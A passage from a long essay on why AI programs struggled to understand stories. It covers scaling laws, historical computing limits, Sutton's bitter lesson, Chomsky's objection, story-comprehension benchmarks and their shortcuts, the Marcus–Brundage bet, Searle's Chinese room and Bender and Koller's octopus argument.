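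The formula predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text. It doesn't predict which abilities the model will have at a given loss, so nobody could have used it to tell when a model would be able to explain Janet's remark. Suppose an answer has ten pieces and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each piece right 80 per cent of the time, it gets 11 per cent of the answers right. At 95 per cent, it gets 60 per cent of them right. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in ability came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

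The formula also doesn't cover further training after a network has learned to predict text. In 2022, OpenAI trained a small model further, using answers that people had written and ranked. Judges preferred its replies to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that even a company's next flagship model may take less computation to train than its predecessor. And because the laws are curves fitted to experiments, they may not hold at sizes that nobody has tried.

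### A year's work in 1970

If loss depends this heavily on computation, a researcher in 1970 could hardly have succeeded by this route. Moravec had long blamed slow machines. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he estimated that they were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The PDP-10, which AI laboratories used for most of the 1970s, managed just under one. By the later estimate, it was about 100 million times too slow, and the gap between this figure and the one from 1978 shows how rough such estimates are.

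A comparison with a real language model doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. A PDP-10 running at one MIPS without a break would therefore carry out

10⁶ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 3.15 × 10¹³

instructions in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, although it labels the figure low-precision. Dividing one by the other gives about 670 billion years, or nearly fifty times the age of the universe. A hundred thousand PDP-10s working together would still have needed almost seven million years.

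The figure of one MIPS probably overstates the PDP-10's speed for this work. The first PDP-10s were probably slower than that, and GPT-4's training consists of arithmetic on numbers with fractions, which took a PDP-10 longer than an ordinary instruction. The fastest computer of about 1970, the CDC 7600, did about 10 million such operations a second on carefully written programs and 36 million at its peak. Training GPT-4 would have taken it 67 billion years at the lower rate and 18 billion at the peak rate. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days, and Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one data centre could by then repeat the training 23 times a month.

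GPT-4 may be an unfair standard, because it covers law, chemistry and much else that has no place in a story for four-year-olds. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft trained networks with fewer than 10 million weights to write short, mostly coherent stories in a small child's vocabulary. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so training 10 million weights on 500 million pieces takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. That would take about a thousand years on a PDP-10, a century on a CDC 7600, and a year on a 1990 supercomputer, which did a billion calculations a second by Moravec's figures.

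This rough calculation makes the past look more capable than it was, because nobody in 1990 knew how to design such a network, and larger language models wrote the stories it learned from. Still, it suggests that the shortage of computing power was decisive in the 1970s and much less so by the 1990s, at least for simple stories.

### Hanson's question and Sutton's lesson

According to Moravec, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near one MIPS. As machines got cheaper, laboratories bought more of them instead of faster ones. Chess programs were an exception, because manufacturers lent their best machines for the publicity.

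Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that a shortage of computing power explained the stall. Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed was the limit. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster hardware would not necessarily help with those. Moravec replied that leading figures such as McCarthy hadn't believed they needed more power, and that most intelligence is unconscious and requires both enormous computation and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster machines would speed up the collection of that knowledge.

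It was a good question at the time, because Cyc's staff typed in its knowledge by hand, and a faster computer didn't make them type faster. Language models provide a better answer than Moravec had in 1998. The amount a program learns from text depends on how much computation it can use, so a lack of computing power can be part of the reason such a program lacks knowledge.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, generalised from chess, Go, speech and vision. His argument goes like this:

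1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Later it stops helping, and even gets in the way, because such programs are less suited to using more computation.
4. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
5. So the breakthroughs eventually come from general methods, search and learning, that improve with more computation.

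In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for example, statistical programs that did more computation beat programs that used hand-built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Moravec described a similar change in programs that read printed text. On computers of about 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. As machines passed 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples took over.

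Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, pointing out that people had designed the networks that supposedly proved human design didn't matter. Their design included the assumption that a pattern may appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton's essay mentions that modern vision systems keep this assumption, so the two disagree partly about how much design counts as general. Language models are an awkward example for both of them, because they use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, but learn from human knowledge in written form. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether they were a case of the bitter lesson.

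### More computation for the wrong method

If computing power had been the only thing missing, faster machines should have made the old programs better at understanding text, but the programs only ran faster. On a modern computer, Charniak's umbrella demon would still miss rain that a story didn't mention, and FRUMP could skim a day's news in a moment but would still need its hand-written scripts.

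Word-counting models improved with more text and storage, up to a point. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted sequences of up to five words in about two trillion words of text, several times as much as GPT-3 learned from, and their translations kept getting better as they added more. But a model that predicts each word from only the previous four can't use Janet's motive, so the change of method mattered here even when data were plentiful.

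So the shortage of computing power explains the delay only if there was a method that could have used more of it. Sutton allows for this when he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The means took a long time to find. A practical way to train networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986, and attention in its present form dates from 2017.

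Whether the shortage of computing power counts as a form of mismatch depends on the date. In 1970, machines could run hand-written rules, but those rules didn't suit the problem. Learning from text did, but no machine could do enough of it, so a researcher who switched to it would probably have got nowhere. This was not a mismatch in the ordinary sense, because the better method existed only in outline and nobody could have made it work. It was not quite a hard obstacle either, because the limit lay in the machines. But the problem itself may be part of the reason for the shortage. If every way of acquiring what a child knows about people and paints takes a great deal of computation, any method would have had to wait for more powerful machines.

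By the 1990s, the wrong methods had become a better explanation for the stall than a hard obstacle. Computers were fast enough for useful experiments with learning, and IBM had shown that statistical translation could work better than expected. People who kept writing scripts and rules were using a method that suited neither the problem nor the machines. Norvig, who later worked at Google, spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. He recalls seeing everyone around him make the same switch and nobody switch back.

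### Chomsky's objection

Chomsky did not accept that any of this counted as progress in understanding language. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he said that people who praised statistical models were using a notion of success "novel in the history of science", one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". A model might predict what people say extremely well without explaining why languages are as they are. In March 2023 he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull extended the objection to ChatGPT in *The New York Times*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

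1. A theory of language should explain why human languages have some kinds of rule and not others, and how children learn them from so little.
2. Language models learn from vastly more text than any child hears.
3. They can learn languages of kinds that no human could learn as easily as real ones.
4. So their success explains neither how children learn nor why languages have the rules they do.

Norvig had answered the 2011 version. He agreed that engineering success is not the aim of science, but thought it was evidence, though not proof, that a model had got something right. Chomsky's older arguments applied only to particular models. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment", the verb "fiddles" has to match "she" however many times "ever" comes between them. A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words must fail once there are enough "ever"s, but other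 probabilistic models need not. Norvig also thought that grammar was a matter of degree. Dictionaries say that "quake" takes no object, but somebody has written "It quaked her bowels." Under a theory that sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, this is a mistake unless the rules are changed, while a probabilistic theory can treat it as rare.

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi went further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). He argued that the models are serious theories of language, since they make precise predictions and can be compared with rival theories. Linguists had claimed that nobody could learn grammar from examples without strong inborn constraints on what to look for. The models learned it with hardly any built-in knowledge of grammar, and they learned it together with meaning, though Chomsky's followers had tried to keep the two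 separate.

Researchers have since tested the second and third steps of the argument. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, teams trained models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by the age of thirteen. The best models did almost as well as people at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. This result weakens the second step, though the models could go through the text many times, and most children speak grammatically long before they are thirteen. Lee mentions related evidence from children, a 1996 study in which Jenny Saffran and colleagues found that eight-month-old babies could pick out words in continuous speech just from which sounds tended to follow which.

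The evidence on impossible languages is mixed. For *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues altered English text in ways that no human language uses, such as shuffling the words or placing a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. They reported that small GPT-2 models learned these versions less well than ordinary English, contrary to Chomsky's claim. But in 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison with more languages and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one. These were small models, and neither result shows what a child would do with the same text.

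Chomsky may well be right that a good predictor doesn't explain how people acquire language. But his objection is about understanding people, whereas the stall in AI was a failure to build something. He was also wrong in 1957 to think that a statistical model couldn't even tell his two nonsense sentences apart.

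## What language models can do with stories

A program that can rank two nonsense sentences may still be unable to explain why Janet criticised Jack's paints. Since about 2011, researchers have built benchmarks for abilities between these two. The early ones used a sentence or two, and later ones used whole novels. Models passed the short tests within a few years, but critics found ways to do well on them without following the story.

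### Pronouns and endings

Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators is half of what researchers call a Winograd schema. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these schemas as a test in 2011, naming them after an example of Terry Winograd's. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the rules in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). In another schema, the two sentences differ in one word:

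- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know something about fitting things into containers to tell which is meant. Levesque wanted questions that people could answer without noticing any difficulty but a program could not answer by looking up which words often occur together.

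In a 2015 study by David Bender, people got 92 per cent of the pronoun questions right, while guessing would give 50. The following year, a contest offered $25,000 for a program that reached 90 per cent. The best entry got 58 per cent on 60 similar questions.

Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google then tried a simple method with language models. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and checked which sentence the model rated more probable, "the trophy is too big" or "the suitcase is too big". This method answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 per cent in 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90 per cent in their paper *WinoGrande*, with a model they had trained further on about 40,000 new questions of the same kind.

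Sakaguchi's team doubted that this showed common sense. Some questions can be answered from word associations alone. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose "lions" because it has learned that "predators" tends to occur near that word. The team therefore removed questions from its own collection if a simple program could answer them this way. On the remaining questions, people scored 94 per cent and the best model scored 79. In 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4.

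In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues found another problem. They gave a model credit only if it answered both questions in a pair correctly, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. When they tested well-known models without extra training on such questions, the models did no better than guessing. They concluded that most of the progress had come from training on thousands of similar questions.

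OpenAI found that GPT-3's training text also contained 132 of the 273 standard schemas. This seems to have had only a small effect on GPT-3's score of about 88 per cent, which was 2.6 per cent lower on the questions that did not overlap with that text.

The Story Cloze Test comes closer to measuring story comprehension. Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues introduced it in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016). A program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The program must choose whether Karen then becomes good friends with her roommate or hates her. People got essentially every item right, while the best program in 2016 got 58.5 per cent right.

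A year later, Roy Schwartz and colleagues got 72 per cent with a program that was given only the endings, not the stories. It relied on their style, such as their length and their short sequences of words and letters. The people paid to write the items had written the wrong endings a little differently from the right ones, and the program had learned the difference. Mostafazadeh and others produced a new version of the test with less of this bias in 2018.

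By 2019 a language model had reached about 92 per cent on the original test. Style alone had been enough for only 72 per cent, so the model was probably using the story as well, though a larger network could also have picked up subtler clues in the endings. Either way, the test covers five-sentence stories in which one ending is plainly odd. Janet's remark would make a poor item because the hard part is explaining it, not recognising it as a sensible continuation.

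### Whole novels

Famous books are a bad source of questions for testing language models, because a model may be remembering the text or what thousands of critics and students have written about it. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Kent Chang and colleagues took passages containing a single character's name, removed the name and asked GPT-4 to supply it. People who saw only the passage could not do this. GPT-4 was right 98 per cent of the time for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so it had evidently memorised a good deal of the book.

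*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), by Marzena Karpinska and colleagues, avoided this with a benchmark called NoCha. People who had recently read new novels for pleasure were recruited to write pairs of claims about them, one true and one false, that differed only slightly. In an invented example, one claim might be that Ann burned the letter to protect her brother, and the other that she burned it to protect her husband. The model gets the whole novel and judges each claim separately. It earns a point only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one, so a model that answers "true" every time scores zero. The benchmark has 1,001 pairs about 67 books.

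Plot holes are a different kind of test, because the reader has to notice a problem that no question points to. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet*, Dr Watson has a war wound in his shoulder, but in *The Sign of Four* it is in his leg. Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov made such mistakes to order in *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025):

1. They had a language model divide an existing short story into three acts and list facts that the first act establishes.
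2. The model picked one fact and rewrote the story as if that fact had been different.
3. They joined the original first act to the later acts of the rewritten story, so that the two parts contradicted each other.
4. People checked the results and threw out stories without a real contradiction.

A model then reads a story and decides whether it has a plot hole and, if so, where. The altered stories are new, so the model can't have read them.

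Detective stories pose a question and hide the evidence needed to answer it. *True Detective* (2023), by Maksym Del and Mark Fishel, uses 191 short mysteries from a website where readers try to name the culprit. The stories average 1,200 words, and thousands of attempts by human readers show how hard they are.

Mo Yu and colleagues designed *PRELUDE* (2025) around questions that no single passage could answer. A language model reads an invented account of what a character did before a novel begins, then decides whether the account is consistent with the book. The novel never describes these events, so the evidence is indirect. A reader might have to reject an account of a happy childhood by the sea because the character fears water in one chapter and claims in another never to have left the city. In 88 per cent of cases, the evidence comes from more than one part of the book.

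| Test | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Detective | About 1 in 4 | 47% on average, over 80% for the best | GPT-3 28%, GPT-4 38% (2023) |
| NoCha | 25% | About 97% | GPT-4o 56%, o1-preview about 67% (2024) |
| Finding Flawed Fictions, short stories | 50% | About 76% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 76% (2025) |
| PRELUDE | 50% | More than 15 points above the best system | Several leading models (2025) |

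The models' results on detective stories are the least discouraging, since ordinary readers also got most of the stories wrong. The best model did as well as people at finding plot holes in short stories. But when Ahuja and colleagues tried stories of up to a few thousand words, models did much worse, and letting them reason for longer did not reliably help.

In NoCha, the models averaged about 60 per cent when a single sentence in the book gave the answer, but about 42 per cent when the answer depended on the whole book. They also had more trouble with fantasy and science fiction, in which the author has changed the rules of the world and everyday knowledge is a worse guide. One would expect this of systems that learned common sense from ordinary text.

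Karpinska and colleagues found that models often gave inaccurate explanations even for claims they had judged correctly. When Yu and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answers, the gap between models and people grew to more than 30 points. In the Janet story, a model could likewise pick "she wants the paints" from a list for a bad reason.

These results date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Models improved even within that period. Fiction.liveBench, a test run by a website for serial fiction, requires models to work out what characters in long stories know and want. In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly for texts of roughly 90,000 words, the length of a typical novel. The website keeps most of its questions private, which prevents leaks but makes the result hard to check. The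 older scores show what was difficult about novels but are a poor guide to how well a 2026 model would do.

### New films and a bet

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later wrote with Lenat about Cyc, proposed a broader test in *The New Yorker* in 2014. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had just fooled a third of the judges in a version of the Turing test, mostly by changing the subject. Marcus suggested that a program should instead watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug dealer in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. He added that no program could watch an episode of *The Simpsons* and say when to laugh, as any bright teenager can.

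YouTube now offers part of this, with a button that lets viewers ask a language model about the video they are watching. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8 per cent on Video-MME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about 900 videos. But most of those videos are not dramas, and a correct answer about *Breaking Bad* would prove little, because fans have explained Walter White's motives at length online. Marcus still insisted in 2025 that nobody had met his challenge.

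Understanding jokes was harder for the models. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Jack Hessel and colleagues, 2023) tested them on *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. Given a cartoon and five captions, people picked the one written for it 94 per cent of the time, about 30 points more often than the best model that worked from the picture. In more than two thirds of comparisons, judges preferred a person's explanation of the joke to one by GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had a written description of the cartoon.

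Marcus turned his examples into bets. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 wager against Elon Musk's forecasts that required an AI to meet at least three of five conditions. In December 2024, Marcus agreed on a longer list with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000.

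Two of the tasks concern stories. In one, the system watches a mainstream film that it hasn't seen before, without reading reviews. It has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise the film without giving spoilers or making things up, and explain who the characters are, what they want and how this changes. In the other, it reads new novels and reliably answers similar questions about them, "going beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". The terms allow around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

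Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reports that he said much the same about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the caveat that this was as far as he knew. Marcus has a stake in the outcome and did not go through the tasks one by one, so his remarks are weak evidence about films and novels in particular. His view of the novel task is plausible if "reliably" means hardly ever making a mistake, but much less plausible if the standard is an ordinary reader, who also forgets things and mixes up minor characters.

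More generally, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks, which developers can often game, is different from coping flexibly with new situations. The history of the Story Cloze Test supports them. But a new novel is a new situation, at least in its plot, so results from tests like NoCha are harder to dismiss on these grounds.

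The result of the bet will also be a poor measure of story comprehension. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise and four as testing the limits of the most capable people. Even if AI masters the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four to win, and those include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. On a separate question, they gave a 99 per cent chance that AI could read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

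### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests are about what happened in a story and why. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) used theories of narrative to list fifty tasks involved in understanding a story, then looked for benchmarks that measured them. Of the 78 benchmarks they examined, half had no data available, and only ten were a good match for a task on the list. Together, existing benchmarks covered about 27 per cent of the tasks.

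They found almost nothing on how a story is told. Readers notice, for example, whose point of view a scene takes and when an author is holding something back. A thriller writer may reveal the murderer on the first page to create suspense or on the last to create surprise, and a model could answer every question about the murder without detecting the difference.

Benchmarks also tend to use questions with one right answer, because a computer can mark them. Hamilton and colleagues count a character's motives among the things reasonable readers may disagree about. Janet's remark could be a trick or an honest opinion, and a multiple-choice test would have to mark one of these answers wrong. A better test might compare the range of a model's answers, and the probability it gives each one, with those of a group of readers.

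Researchers disagree about how general such measures should be. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends separate measures for particular qualities of a narrative instead of a single benchmark for how good it is. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups narrative with humour, sarcasm, metaphor, empathy and persuasion. It argues that AI has largely mastered literal meaning but still has serious difficulty with these, which depend on connecting clues to intentions and background knowledge.

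*LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to measure a neglected quality of stories. It tested whether models could recognise what each event contributes to a story's pace. It sorted events from chapters of English fiction into three kinds. "Impulses" move the plot forward, "resonances" fill in the scene, and "pauses" hold the reader in the moment. At the start of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the White Rabbit running past is an impulse, Alice's sister reading is a resonance, and Alice's thought about books without pictures is a pause. Familiarity with *Alice* would not help a model much, since the labels were new.

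The researchers gave each model the chapter with the event words already marked. The model had to label every event and link it to the one it depended on. If *a* is the score for labels and *b* the score for links, the overall score is

2ab / (a + b),

which is low whenever either part is low. In its thinking mode, which lets it reason before answering, GPT-5.1 scored 0.24 for labels and 0.68 for links, or 0.36 overall. The best overall score among the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, was 0.52.

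The test has problems, so this weakness may be less serious than it looks. Human annotators agreed much less on the labels (0.49) than on the links (0.76), which Lu and colleagues attribute to literary interpretation being open-ended. They settled the disagreements by discussion and then treated one reading as correct, but did not report how a new human reader would score. The ranking is also odd, because GPT-4o did better than the much newer GPT-5.2 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than Claude Opus 4.5. The test probably measures, in part, how well a model applies an unfamiliar set of labels.

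### Janet's remark today

Asking a model about Janet and Jack would prove little, because people have been writing about the example since 1972. Researchers have tested much the same inference with other stories. *Social IQa* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of about 38,000 questions, many of them about why someone did something. In one, Jordan wants to tell Tracy a secret and leans towards her, and the right answer is that Jordan doesn't want anyone else to hear. People got 84 per cent of the questions right, and the best model at the time got 64.5 per cent. Two years later, a model called UNICORN reached 83 per cent.

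Those questions were multiple-choice, and UNICORN had been trained on others like them. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues used open questions from psychology and compared language models' answers with those of 1,907 people. Some of the stories contained hints. In one, a man tells his wife that he wants to wear his blue shirt but it is very creased, implying that he wants her to iron it. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising such requests, and at stories in which characters lie or hold false beliefs. The researchers also wrote new stories to check that the model had not simply memorised published ones.

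GPT-4 did worse on stories about tactless remarks. In one, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful but often would not say whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, because this was not stated in the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, it answered correctly. It had made the same inference that readers make, but was too cautious to give it as a definite answer.

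Language models now routinely do most of what Charniak tried to program for the story of Janet and Jack. They can work out which paints "those paints" are, that "funny" is a criticism, and that someone may criticise a thing in order to get it. Nobody has to write a demon in advance for each way Janet might try to get the paints. If she offered Jack her crayons instead, a model could interpret the offer using the same general knowledge. It can also read the story in ordinary English, which Charniak left to another program.

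The clearest remaining weaknesses appear when a story is long or leaves its main point unsaid. Melanie Subbiah and colleagues, in *Reading Subtext* (2024), had three language models summarise short stories that had never been put online, then asked the stories' writers to judge the summaries. Each model, including GPT-4, made factual mistakes in more than half of its summaries, and all three struggled with difficult subtext. A person who misread Janet's remark in the same way might summarise her story as being about a girl giving advice on painting.

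Writing stories is a separate ability from understanding them, and Liu and colleagues found that research on it lags behind. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov (2022), in *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?*, argued that more data and computing power could not fix models' weakness at writing stories. This was at least too pessimistic, since ChatGPT was writing passable stories by the end of that year. Their better point was that nobody had an agreed way to evaluate how good a story is.

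Experts have since found consistent faults in models' stories. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers apply 14 tests of creativity to stories from *The New Yorker* and from language models. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the magazine's. *LitVISTA* cites other work showing that models' plots are more uniformly cheerful than people's, with weaker suspense and turning points that come too early. Ahuja and colleagues found that when a model wrote new versions of human stories, the rate of detected plot holes more than doubled.

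Some of these faults may come from how companies train chatbots rather than from a limit on what the models can learn. In 2025, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduates of leading writing programmes and language models to imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the graduates' work when the models were given only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's work. But the excerpts were at most 450 words, so the model did not have to keep a plot going.

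## Whether answering questions about a story is understanding it

Some philosophers would accept every result in these tests and still deny that any program had understood a story. John Searle made the best-known argument for this view when he criticised Schank's story programs. If these philosophers are right, the obstacle that stopped Charniak may still be there, and better answers only make it harder to see.

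### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) starts with a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could answer questions like this from their scripts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* names SAM as the program Searle had in mind. Searle wanted to refute the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

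Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes other symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call his replies answers. Searle supposed that these answers were as good as a native speaker's, but that he would have no idea they had anything to do with a restaurant.

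The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. He argued that programs respond only to the form of symbols, that people's thoughts have meaning, and that form alone is not enough for meaning. The Chinese room is his evidence for the last claim. He concluded that no machine could think just by running a program, though he accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that do.

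The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system, including Searle, the rules and his notes, might understand Chinese even though Searle himself doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that Searle would know about any understanding in his own head. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that parts of people's brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the people themselves can't solve them. Another philosopher, David Cole, suggested asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone else, with different memories and beliefs, who existed because Searle was running the program. Cole's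 example doesn't prove that such a person would exist, but Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule it out.

Searle's room may also seem convincing because readers imagine the man with the rule book as a tourist with a phrase book. GPT-3 does about two operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 11,000 years to do the same. Daniel Dennett thought that speed was essential to intelligence, while the philosopher Tim Maudlin thought that even an extremely slow system could think. Either way, anyone's intuition about what a process of this size would produce is hard to trust.

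Another objection, the robot reply, is that a computer could connect its symbols to the world if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and he wouldn't even know they came from a camera. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. Fodor replied that even if a man following rules is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, that doesn't show every link is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

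Searle also denied that simulating a brain would produce understanding. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand anything. When critics pointed out that people judge each other's understanding only by behaviour, he replied that he was asking what people attribute to each other when they attribute understanding, not how they know that others have it. He accepted that it would be reasonable to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved exactly like a person, but only until someone discovered that it was running a program.

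### A barrier that no answer could reveal

If Searle is right, there is a hard obstacle in the strictest sense, because no program could overcome it. But this obstacle can't explain the stall. Searle assumed that the room gave perfect answers, so the obstacle he described doesn't prevent a program from answering well. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about restaurants and similar situations, and that limit must have had another cause.

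Giving programs harder stories also can't test whether they really understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if machines used language as well as people in every context and still didn't "really" understand it, real understanding would be undetectable and irrelevant to what people use language for. Whether a machine had experiences might still matter a great deal, but an engineer who wanted a program to explain Janet's remark wouldn't notice anything missing.

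Asking the machine whether it understands doesn't help answer the question. According to the encyclopedia, in 2024 ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words, then that Searle's argument did apply to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have written a great deal in support of both positions, so a model trained on their writing could produce either answer whether or not it was true.

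### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made a related argument that does predict bad answers. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that a model trained only to predict text could not learn what the text means. The paper followed a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won a conference award, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*.

They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. In Charniak's story, e is Janet's remark about the paints, and i includes her attempt to make Jack want them less. The remark also has a conventional meaning, that the paints make the picture look odd, which would be the same whoever said it. Their argument runs as follows:

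1. Both kinds of meaning connect language to something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text sees the expressions and nothing they connect to.
3. The expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out the connections.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, however much text it sees.
5. A sufficiently sensitive test would expose this.

In their example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

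The octopus manages small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with anything. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

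Current language models give sensible advice about bears. This is some evidence against the prediction, but people have written a lot about bear attacks, and a model could be repeating what they wrote. Bender and Koller argued that repetition would eventually fail because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But it would need infinite memory only if it stored each pair separately, like the tables in Yudkowsky's parable. The networks trained on modular addition learned a compact method instead, and a language model might do the same.

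Critics have also questioned the third step. If words relate to each other much as things in the world do, a learner might get most of the structure from text and need only a few examples to connect it to the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed models what "left" meant using small grids of typed characters, then tested related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could apply several words that the examples had not covered. An octopus like this would still need someone to show it a few things, but far fewer than if it had learned nothing about meaning.

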